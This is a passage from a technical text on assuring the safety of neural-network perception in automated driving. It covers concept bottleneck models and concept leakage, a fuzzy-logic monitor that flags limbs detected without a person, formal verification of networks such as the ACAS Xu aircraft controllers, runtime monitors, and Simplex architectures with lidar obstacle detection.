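In all the set-ups that worked, Schwalbe and Schels could set more than half of the embedding's weights to zero without reducing the overlap, and sometimes doing so increased it. This is encouraging for splitting the network, because a concept that depends on fewer activations should be easier to isolate.

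The experiment tested only whether engineers can find concepts. Schwalbe and Schels did not enforce a concept, verify a rule or split the classifier. The 98.2 per cent accuracy belongs to the original network, so it does not show how enforcement or splitting would affect accuracy. Schwalbe and Schels expected enforcement to do no harm, because other researchers had improved networks by training them on related tasks and rules.

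### Building concepts in from the start

A concept bottleneck model avoids the search by fixing the concepts before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give one layer a single neuron per concept and train each neuron to signal its concept. A function g maps the image x to the concepts, and f maps the concepts to the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The model has the structure that Schwalbe and Schels hope to obtain by splitting a network.

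There are three ways to train it. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the final answer.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs.

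| Model | Bird species correct | Typical error in knee grade (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points on the bird task and did not reduce it on the knee task. Its concept predictions were also more accurate than those Koh and colleagues could recover afterwards from an ordinary network. The bottleneck model predicted about 97 per cent of the bird concepts correctly, compared with 91 per cent for a linear classifier trained on the ordinary network's activations.

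A person can also overwrite a predicted concept and see how the answer changes. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error on the knee task from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Nobody could make such corrections in a moving car, but engineers could overwrite concepts to test a sign classifier. Changing the signal for the first digit from 3 to 5 should change the classifier's answer from 30 to 50.

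Concepts can also reduce reliance on accidental features. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network identified 37 per cent of the birds and the joint model 52 per cent. Each concept had appeared with many backgrounds during training, because several species shared it. Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on the kind of change. Even 52 per cent would be far too low for a safety function.

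### Pedestrian detectors based on body parts

*Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) applies similar ideas to pedestrian detection, the task that Schwalbe and Schels had in mind. The thesis builds on earlier papers with Frank Bonarens and Frank Köster. Its first interpretable detector learned four prototypes, which are typical patterns of activations at the centre of a pedestrian. On street photographs, it detected clearly visible pedestrians close to the car better than an ordinary detector did, but people could hardly tell how the prototypes differed.

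The later detector uses the named concepts head, torso, arm and leg, each with its own vector in an internal layer. For each position in the image, the network computes the squared distance between the local activations and every concept vector, and assigns a body part if that part's vector is close enough. Additional terms in the loss function pull the activations for each body part towards its vector and push other activations away. The network marks the body parts and draws a box around each pedestrian.

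Feifel compared this detector with one that marks the same body parts but does not organise its activations around concept vectors. The main measure averages the share of missed pedestrians over several permitted rates of false alarms. It covers clearly visible people in the foreground, the zone in which a car travelling at 30 km/h could no longer brake in time. On synthetic images, the results depended on the design of the layers that extract features:

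| Feature extractor | Concept-based detector | Comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| MDLA | 2.44% missed | 2.71% missed |
| HRNet | 3.38% missed | 3.24% missed |

The concept vectors therefore did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. They also made the separation of body parts and background in the activations much clearer. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect separation, the concept-based detector scored 0.85 and the comparison detector 0.52. On a stricter version of the measure, the concept-based detector scored 0.91, and changing the hue of the images lowered this score by 0.11.

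An assessor could use these figures as evidence about the detector's representation, but only for conditions like those in the test images. They do not show that an orderly representation prevents dangerous misses. With the HRNet layers, the concept-based detector missed slightly more people than the comparison detector.

### Concepts that do not drive the decision

Engineers may be able to read a concept from a network that does not use it. In the two-neuron example, v = (0.8, 0.6) signals a 3. Suppose the network's score for a 30 km/h sign is h = −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. Moving the activations from (2, 1) to (2.8, 1.6) raises the concept score from 2.2 to 3.2 but leaves h at −0.4, so the signal for a 3 has no effect on the network's answer.

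The digit experiment measured only whether the signal was readable. Schwalbe and Schels note that a derivative along the concept vector, as in TCAV, can show how much a concept contributes to a decision, but they report no such measurement. In the example above, TCAV would give a sensitivity of zero. Koh and colleagues consider analysis after training inherently limited because nobody knows how to change the activations so that only one concept changes.

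Feifel's detector has a related weakness. It predicts a pedestrian's box separately instead of assembling the pedestrian from the body parts it finds, and simple rules check whether the box is plausible given those parts. The network can therefore correctly find a head and legs but still miss the pedestrian because it draws no box. Feifel lists building pedestrians from their parts as future work.

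A strict bottleneck solves this problem by design, since f receives only the concepts. However, some models called bottlenecks are less strict. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four architectures and finds that one predicts its answer from the image instead of from its concepts. An assessor would therefore have to check the network's connections as well as the type of model.

### Concept leakage

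Even in a strict bottleneck, a concept signal can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. For example, a neuron for "3" might output 0.91 for a 3 on one kind of sign and 0.97 for a 3 on another. Both values mean that the digit is present, but f can learn to use the difference.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, demonstrated it with the knee X-rays. They trained models with a single concept each and compared each model with a predictor given that concept's true value. A model that passed on only the concept should do no better than this predictor. Across the ten concepts, the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, and the predictor's from 0.59 to 0.80. The extra accuracy must have come from other information in the concept signal. Independent training gave results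 close to the predictor's, because f had learned only from true concept values.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each bird concept. The wing-pattern concept responded to the whole bird, even with independent training. This evidence is weaker because they suspect the mapping methods may not suit such models.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ the model's signal for it and Y the correct answer to the task. The signal leaks information about the task if

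I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A signal for one concept can also leak by carrying more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does.

Leakage undermines the formal rules in Schwalbe and Schels's workflow. A solver might prove that the second part of a sign classifier outputs "30" whenever the signals for 3 and 0 are high. If the signal for 3 also depends on the background, the proof still holds for the signal but no longer shows what the classifier does with an actual 3.

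Independent training is the simplest remedy, but it had one of the lowest accuracies on birds. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "minimal" models with an additional part that predicts each internal representation from its concept alone. Training the model to make these predictions accurate discourages the representations from carrying other information.

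Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether all leakage should be removed. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list loses accuracy. For example, digits alone cannot distinguish a speed-limit sign from the sign that ends the limit. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a model with independent training achieved 47.6 per cent accuracy, while a model with the same concepts and 500 additional neurons with no assigned meaning achieved 73.3 per cent.

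This second model still used its concepts despite the additional neurons. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga replaced the predicted concepts with their true values and penalised wrong answers, which encourages f to rely on the concepts. Averaged across species, 4.3 of the five most influential inputs were the same as in the strict model. Two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.5. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

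This is a good argument for leakage where people want accurate answers with partial explanations, but it is less convincing for a safety case that depends on rules about concepts. Much of the 26-percentage-point gain comes from information outside the 22 concepts, and rules about those concepts cannot constrain that information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage might help a model to exploit accidental features of its training data, but regards this as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to refute it. For a safety function, a longer list of concepts would be better than 500 unnamed signals, if engineers can find and label the missing concepts.

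Low leakage scores can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters*, the architecture that bypasses its concepts has the lowest score, 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck. Its concepts leak almost nothing because it does not base its answers on them.

### The cost of labels

Concept methods need examples in which someone has marked the concepts. Digits appear in nearly the same place on every speed-limit sign of a given class, so Schwalbe and Schels could define their position once per class. Pedestrians bend, turn and disappear behind cars, so people would have to mark body parts separately in each photograph. Koh and colleagues point out that needing fewer training images partly offsets the work of labelling. With concept labels, their sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match an ordinary network trained on all of them.

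Feifel used synthetic images, for which the software that draws the scene also supplies the labels. The difficulty is the transfer to real streets. The table shows results for clearly visible pedestrians in the foreground of real photographs:

| Training | Pedestrians missed | Overlap for body parts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison detector, synthetic images only | 11.74% | 47.9% |
| Concept-based detector, synthetic images only | 9.98% | 60.1% |
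| Concept-based detector, with unlabelled real photographs added | 3.09% | 66.7% |
| Comparison detector, labelled real photographs | 0.24% | 74.9% |

Concepts helped the detector cope with real images, and unlabelled photographs helped further, but the best detector trained without real labels still missed about 13 times as many pedestrians as the one trained with them. This is a strong reason to pay for labels when the detector has a safety function.

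Another option is to have a different model label the images. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes how models trained on both images and text allow concept bottlenecks to be built without labelling each image by hand. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared such machine labels with human ones. For birds, the best labelling model was right 97 per cent of the time when it reported a concept, and it found 90 per cent of the concepts present. For simple computer-drawn shapes, the best model scored only about 30 per cent on both measures. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawings were too unlike the images the models had been trained on.

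A model with poor concepts could still give good answers. One bottleneck model trained with machine labels had to say whether a drawing contained a particular red object. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on this task but only 0.31 for concept accuracy, while a model trained with human labels scored 0.99 on both. A developer who tested only the final answers would have missed the problem. Debole and colleagues suggest asking people to label the concepts on which the machine does badly, but developers need some reliable human labels to identify those concepts.

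## Pedestrian detection: checking a network's concepts against logical rules

Once a detector has outputs for body parts, engineers can compare them with the people it detects. If the network detects an arm but no person there, it has probably made a mistake. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, built a monitor on this idea. Their main rule is that heads and limbs belong to a person. The monitor works on trained detectors without changing their weights and needs only one run of the network per image.

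### From a rule to an alarm

For a pixel p, the rule is

IsBodyPart(p) → IsPartOfAPerson(p)

The arrow means "implies". The left side is true if the pixel belongs to an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle, and the right side is true if the detector reports a person there or close by. An ordinary detector reports people but not body parts, so Schwalbe and colleagues first trained a small linear model on one layer's activations to mark each part, as in the digit experiment. The training labels came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had marked people's eyes and joints. A program drew circles at these points and lines along the limbs.

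The second step is to calibrate the outputs so that they can be read as probabilities. For example, about 90 per cent of the pixels with an output of 0.9 should show the body part. On one detector, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.62 with Dice loss, a common choice for marking regions, and 0.146 with binary cross-entropy. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore used cross-entropy. They then applied a Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain the small model's weights are and adjusts its confidence to match. This reduced the gap only slightly, to 0.140.

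Next, the monitor gives every pixel inside a person's box the detector's score for that box. Each pixel now has a body-part value a and a person value b, both between 0 and 1, which the monitor treats as degrees of truth. Logic that allows such intermediate values is called fuzzy logic.

The fourth step evaluates the rule. Suppose a pixel has a limb value of 0.9 and a person value of 0.2. Łukasiewicz logic, one of the standard fuzzy logics, gives

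min(1, 1 − a + b) = min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.2) = 0.3

The rule is 0.3 true, so the alarm score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Other logics use other formulas. The table compares them on this pixel and on a borderline one:

| Logic | Truth of "limb implies person" | Alarm score for a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Alarm score for a = 0.55, b = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gödel | max(1 − a, b) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
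| Product | 1 − a + ab | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Boolean | 1 if a < 0.5 or b ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Boolean version rounds each value to true or false before it applies the rule, so it gives both pixels the highest possible alarm score. The fuzzy versions keep the difference between a clear contradiction and a doubtful one.

Gödel and product logic also have a second form of implication, which for product logic is b/a, capped at 1. This form can produce a high alarm score even when both values are tiny. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the implication is 0.5, so the alarm score is also 0.5, although the network signals almost nothing at that pixel. The product formula in the table gives an alarm score of 0.02. Schwalbe and colleagues dropped the second form after it caused many false alarms in preliminary tests.

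Finally, the monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. It scores a whole image by averaging the scores in every 33-by-33-pixel window, roughly the height of a head in the test photographs, and taking the highest average. The averaging prevents a single noisy pixel from triggering an alarm.

### Results on two detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the monitor on Mask R-CNN and on EfficientDet D1, which is about a third of the size. Both detectors were trained on COCO, and the test images came from a separate part of the same dataset. An image counted as faulty if pixels from people the detector missed filled at least half of some window. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of faulty images that the monitor flags). A perfect monitor scores 1.

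| Version | Mask R-CNN, threshold 0.5 | Mask R-CNN, best threshold | EfficientDet, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.146 | 0.455 | 0.421 | 0.749 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.282 | 0.462 | 0.557 | 0.752 |
| Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.295 | 0.461 | 0.592 | 0.755 |
| Product, calibrated | 0.243 | 0.465 | 0.523 | 0.753 |

At the default threshold, fuzzy logic roughly doubled the score for Mask R-CNN and clearly raised it for EfficientDet. When each version used its best threshold, the advantage almost disappeared. Fuzzy logic is therefore mainly useful when developers have no labelled data for choosing a threshold or doubt that the chosen threshold will suit new conditions. Calibration had a smaller effect and did not always help.

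On EfficientDet, one setting of the monitor flagged at least 98 per cent of the faulty images, and at least 60 per cent of its alarms were right, but this is probably little better than raising an alarm on every image. A constant alarm would find all the faulty images, and its precision would equal the share of images that are faulty. Schwalbe and colleagues give that share as 27.7 per cent, which fits the scores for Mask R-CNN. At that share, a constant alarm would have an F1 score of 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the best monitor. The scores for EfficientDet point to a share of about 58 per cent, so a constant alarm would have a precision of about 58 per cent there.

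The results are more convincing at a stricter setting, where at least 95 per cent of the monitor's alarms were right, although it found only about a tenth of the faulty images. The monitor is better at locating errors than at judging whole images. A random pixel from a missed person has a higher alarm score than a random pixel from elsewhere about 83 to 85 per cent of the time. A car could use the locations of alarms to ignore those far from its path.

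The weakness is partly due to the added outputs, because a monitor cannot reliably report a contradiction between limbs and people if it often misplaces the limbs. On Mask R-CNN, the outputs' overlap with the labelled body parts ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes. All five overlaps were lower on EfficientDet.

The reverse rule, that a person should have a body part, is meant to catch cases where the detector reports a person who isn't there. Such errors were rare, at 1.60 per cent of Mask R-CNN's predictions and 0.03 per cent of EfficientDet's. Even with the best threshold, the rule's F1 score was only about 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest using the rule to select images for human review.

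Reviewing the images with the worst scores gave more practical results. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person when an object split the view of them in two, and it appeared to confuse people with animals and puppets. Developers can respond to such findings by adding suitable training images.

### When both signals are missing

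An implication is true whenever its left side is false. In the earlier example of the woman in dark clothes at night, if the network gives her a limb value of 0.05 and a person value of 0.02, Łukasiewicz logic gives min(1, 1 − 0.05 + 0.02) = 0.97, so the alarm score is 0.03. The other logics give similarly low scores, so the monitor cannot distinguish the woman from an empty road.

This blind spot is serious because the body-part outputs are not independent of the detector. They are computed from its internal activations, so darkness that hides a person from the detector is likely to weaken them too. The monitor helps when the network has recognised part of a person but failed to detect the person, but not when the relevant information never reached the layer being monitored. Comparison with another sensor, such as a laser scanner, could reveal some of these misses.

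For the same reason, a high consistency score is weak evidence of safety. The rule's average truth value over the test images was at least 0.975 for both detectors in every version of the logic. Most pixels show background, where the rule holds automatically.

Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules about anatomy can contain human bias. A rule that expects visible limbs may protect some people less well, such as those whose clothing hides their arms and legs. An assessor would therefore need separate results for different groups of pedestrians, as well as for darkness and real road scenes, but the experiments on everyday photographs do not provide these.

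### Proving a property for every input

The monitor checks a rule on one image at a time. Formal verification aims to prove something stronger, that a property holds for every input x in a defined set X. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this when X is infinite.

The two-neuron detector from the discussion of neuron coverage is small enough to show how a solver searches for a violation. It reports a pedestrian if f(s) + f(b) − 1 > 0, where s is the outline's resemblance to a person and b is the brightness. Suppose it must detect every pedestrian with s between 0.9 and 1, at any brightness from 0 to 1. Since f leaves positive numbers unchanged, the solver looks for values with

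s + b − 1 ≤ 0

The solver finds s = 0.9 and b = 0.05, which give −0.05. These values describe the pedestrian at night that the coverage measures failed to reveal. If the requirement covers only brightness of at least 0.2, the smallest possible result is 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.1, so no violation exists and the solver has proved the property.

Larger networks are harder to check because the function f, known as a rectified linear unit or ReLU, consists of two straight pieces, one for negative sums and one for positive sums. If a neuron computes f(b − 0.5) and b can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the solver may have to consider two cases, one where b is below 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0, and one where b is at least 0.5 and it outputs b − 0.5. Each case contains only linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm can handle quickly.

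A network with n ReLUs can require checking 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Solvers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. For example, if b lies between 0.6 and 1, b − 0.5 is always positive, so the solver can skip one of the two cases.

### The ACAS Xu aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made this approach work on networks built for a real application, the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading,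 and the speeds of both aircraft.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm. During the search, it lets a ReLU's input and output violate the ReLU function temporarily, then adjusts them until they satisfy it. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after correcting it five times. Once it had split about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

The table shows some of the results. The times are totals for all the networks that gave the result.

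| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (a low score means good advice) | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In a set of situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
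| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | Violation found in the one network tested | 11 hours |

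Another property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report was later found to be acceptable. A counterexample can therefore result from a badly chosen requirement as well as from a bad network.

Solvers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on problems that include the ten ACAS Xu properties. Three tools solved all 186 problems based on these properties within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved about 94 per cent of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

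Image networks remain harder to verify, and size is only part of the difficulty. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems in one set that used small image classifiers. Contributors chose those problems partly because they were difficult. The competition also includes a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, whereas the EfficientDet model in the limb experiment processed images with about 150 times as many pixels.

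Solvers can also give wrong answers. On the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. They list none for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. An assessor should not have to rely on a solver's ranking to trust its answers. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

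### Why a pedestrian rule cannot start from pixels

Each input to ACAS Xu is a distance, an angle or a speed, so engineers can write "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as a range of numbers. A pedestrian detector instead receives a grid of brightness values. A given pixel can be bright or dark whether or not the image contains a pedestrian, and because of the grounding problem, nobody knows a set of inequalities that picks out exactly the images that contain one.

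Most image problems in the competition therefore concern small changes to a particular picture. For a picture x₀, the set X contains every image x with

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

A common choice of ε is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. For the simplified object detector, the property is that at least one box still identifies the same object throughout this set. A proof of this property is useful evidence of robustness around that picture, but it does not cover the same pedestrian a metre further to the left, or any pedestrian in another picture.

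The added body-part outputs could supply some of the missing vocabulary. They are ordinary calculations on the network's activations, so a solver could search near a photograph for an image with a limb value above 0.9 and a person value below 0.5. Schwalbe and colleagues did not attempt this. A proof that no such image exists nearby would be only as reliable as the limb output, which may be inaccurate or encode other information. Searching all possible images would be even less useful, because nearly all of them are meaningless noise.

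Another option is to put an image generator, itself a network, in front of the network being checked. In one competition problem, the generator draws a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle, and the other network estimates that distance from the image. The solver treats both networks as one and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The requirement can then be stated in metres instead of pixels. Two tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it does not apply in fog if the generator never draws fog.

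### Proving only what could happen next

Engineers can prove a property for just the situations that the system could reach in the next few seconds, which covers more than a check on one input but less than a proof for all inputs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this for a safety certificate. The certificate is a function B that gives every state of the system a number, which is negative for all unsafe states. If B also satisfies certain conditions on how the system moves, a system that starts with B at zero or above can never reach an unsafe state. A ReLU network can learn such a function, but someone must then verify that it satisfies the conditions.

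Verifying the certificate in advance for every state takes a lot of computation. If a check needs 100 grid points along each dimension, a system with six dimensions needs 100⁶, or a trillion. A single path through the same space needs only about 100. The path isn't known in advance, so the monitor calculates a region that is certain to contain the next stretch of it and verifies the certificate there. This requires more points than a single path would, but can still require far fewer than the whole space.

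If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and a safe stop takes h seconds, it must also verify the next 2ε + h seconds in less than ε seconds. For a car that needs 3 seconds to stop and is observed every 0.1 seconds, the monitor must check the next 3.2 seconds in under 0.1 seconds, so that the car still has time to stop if the check fails.

Henzinger and colleagues demonstrated the method on a satellite approaching another object. The method assumes that the monitor has the current state and can bound how the system will move. In a car, the state would have to include the positions of pedestrians, which a neural network would have to supply from camera images. If the network missed someone, the monitor would check a state that left that person out.

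### Rules over time

The limb rule applies to each image separately, and Schwalbe and colleagues left behaviour over time to future work. Missing a pedestrian for one frame is less dangerous than missing them for a second, and temporal logic can express this difference with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Temporal-logic rules traditionally refer to measured quantities such as speed and distance, which a camera does not supply directly.

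*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces measured quantities with reference pictures. A pretrained network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is usually similar for similar scenes. A statement such as "the robot is not holding the object" counts as true if the current embedding is within a distance ε of the embedding of at least one suitable reference picture. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule that the statement must always be true fails at the fourth frame, when the robot grasps the object.

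The choice of ε decides how many events the monitor misses. One method, conformal prediction, uses recordings in which the true answer is known for every frame. For each recording, the developers note the largest distance at which the statement was still true. They sort these n distances and choose the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the error rate they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recordings and α = 0.1, k is 90. There is then at least a 90 per cent chance that the monitor will recognise the statement in every frame of a new recording where it is true, provided that the new recording comes from the same conditions. In a simple navigation task, this method raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, compared with a threshold chosen for the best F1 score.

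On real recordings of robot arms, the monitor reached an average F1 score of 0.81, while a small 2024 model that answers questions about images reached 0.39. The comparison covered only five tasks and is weak evidence about current models. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret their statements. A reference picture takes much less work to provide than labelled body parts, but an image can resemble it because of the background rather than the event that matters.

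Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, keep physical quantities in the rules and train a network to estimate them from images. The network predicts a margin, which is positive if a condition holds and negative if it does not. Conformal prediction supplies a safety allowance q, and the monitor certifies a moment as safe only if the predicted margin is at least q. With q = 0.8, the monitor would certify a moment with a predicted margin of 1.2 but not one with a margin of 0.5.

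For a rule such as "the space ahead has been clear for the last 17 steps", the network can predict the margin at each step and take the smallest, or predict the smallest margin directly. The first design has to allow for an error at any of the 17 steps. In a simulated pedestrian crossing where the rule held throughout, the first design needed an allowance of q = 2.25 and certified the rule at 60 per cent of moments, while the direct design needed q = 0.56 and certified it at 87 per cent.

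The 90 per cent guarantee applies to all moments together, so it can hold even if the design fails at the dangerous ones. In tests on recorded Waymo driving data, one safety rule held 96 per cent of the time. The direct design certified 85 per cent of moments, and 98.5 per cent of these certificates were correct. But it certified 32 per cent of the moments when the rule was broken, and the guarantee still held because such moments were rare. Hoxha and colleagues also tested a stricter guarantee that covers every moment of a drive. It produced no false certificates, but the share of certified moments fell to 52 per cent.

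The stricter version is more relevant to an assessor, though its guarantee also assumes that future drives resemble the calibration data. For the Waymo test, Hoxha and colleagues drew small overhead views from recorded traffic instead of using camera pictures, so a pedestrian missing from the record would also be missing from the monitor's input.

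## Obstacle detection: pairing a learned component with one that can be verified

The limb monitor takes its signals from the same network that it checks, so darkness can make both fail at once. Engineers can instead pair the network with a separate, much simpler component whose behaviour they can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) does this for obstacle detection in a self-driving car. A conventional program uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers, to check for anything solid ahead. If the learned system has missed an obstacle, the program can slow or stop the car. The design extends an older one called Simplex.

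### The Simplex architecture

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove this for a faster, more complicated one. They run the fast program first, with a time limit, and allow it to rearrange the items but not alter them. A quick check then tests whether the list is in order. If the fast program finishes late or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if the fast program contains errors.

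Commands to a machine are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks whether the command would leave the machine in a state that a simple backup controller can still handle. If not, the backup takes over. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a secondary controller based on the older and simpler control laws of the Boeing 747.

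In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use the term run time assurance for any mechanism that can alter an unsafe command before the machine carries it out. The commands come from an unverified controller, which may be a person. For example, in May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

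A state counts as safe only if the backup can avoid a violation from then on, so the mechanism must act before the backup loses that ability. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The main controller does not have to be verified to the same standard as the backup, and engineers can change it without repeating the safety proof. This is useful for a network that is often retrained. But an assessor must be able to trust the simple parts, which in the original architecture include both the backup controller and the logic that switches to it (Mehmood, 2021). According to Sha, faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple one, which must also run on time.

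The architecture also depends on knowing the state of the machine and its surroundings. Like the monitor for safety certificates, it cannot by itself correct for a pedestrian the network has missed.

### What the lidar layer can guarantee

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extended the architecture to perception. A "mission layer", in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0 software, drives the car. A "safety layer" searches for obstacles that the mission layer has missed and brakes if the car could hit one before stopping. Bansal and colleagues chose to address missed obstacles after reviewing the official reports on four fatal crashes. In three of them, the system had not detected an object in its path, and in the fourth, at Tempe in 2018, it ignored a pedestrian after changing her classification.

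The safety layer can be simple because avoiding a collision requires only the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. The layer doesn't have to identify the type of object, which largely avoids the grounding problem, because engineers can define an obstacle as something that rises steeply from the road. Salay and Czarnecki recommend this kind of substitution in their decision gate.

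The lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams as it rotates. For each pair of neighbouring beams, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering calculates the slope between the two points they hit:

α = arctan(difference in height / difference in horizontal distance)

The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. The algorithm reports an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next.

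Suppose two neighbouring beams hit a vertical obstacle and the beams below them hit the road. The slope is 0° on the road, some angle α between the last point on the road and the first on the obstacle, and 90° between the two points on the obstacle. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, and the algorithm must detect the obstacle.

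The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle must be taller for two of them to hit it. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), which developed this analysis, simplifies the result to a straight line. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. With the roof lidar in a set of recorded Waymo drives, the exact minimum height was below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

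The guarantee holds only under certain conditions:

- The beams must return to the sensor. Transparent or extremely absorbent surfaces can prevent this, and so can rain, dust and fog. With typical values, haze reduces the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 metres, this means just under 18 centimetres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The roof lidar therefore cannot cover anything closer than 6.7 metres, although lower sensors could.
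- The obstacle's surface must be steeper than the 10° threshold.

Researchers have also adapted the analysis to air taxis, in *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023).

### From detection range to a speed limit

The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking deceleration and L the reaction time of the system, the highest safe speed is

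v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

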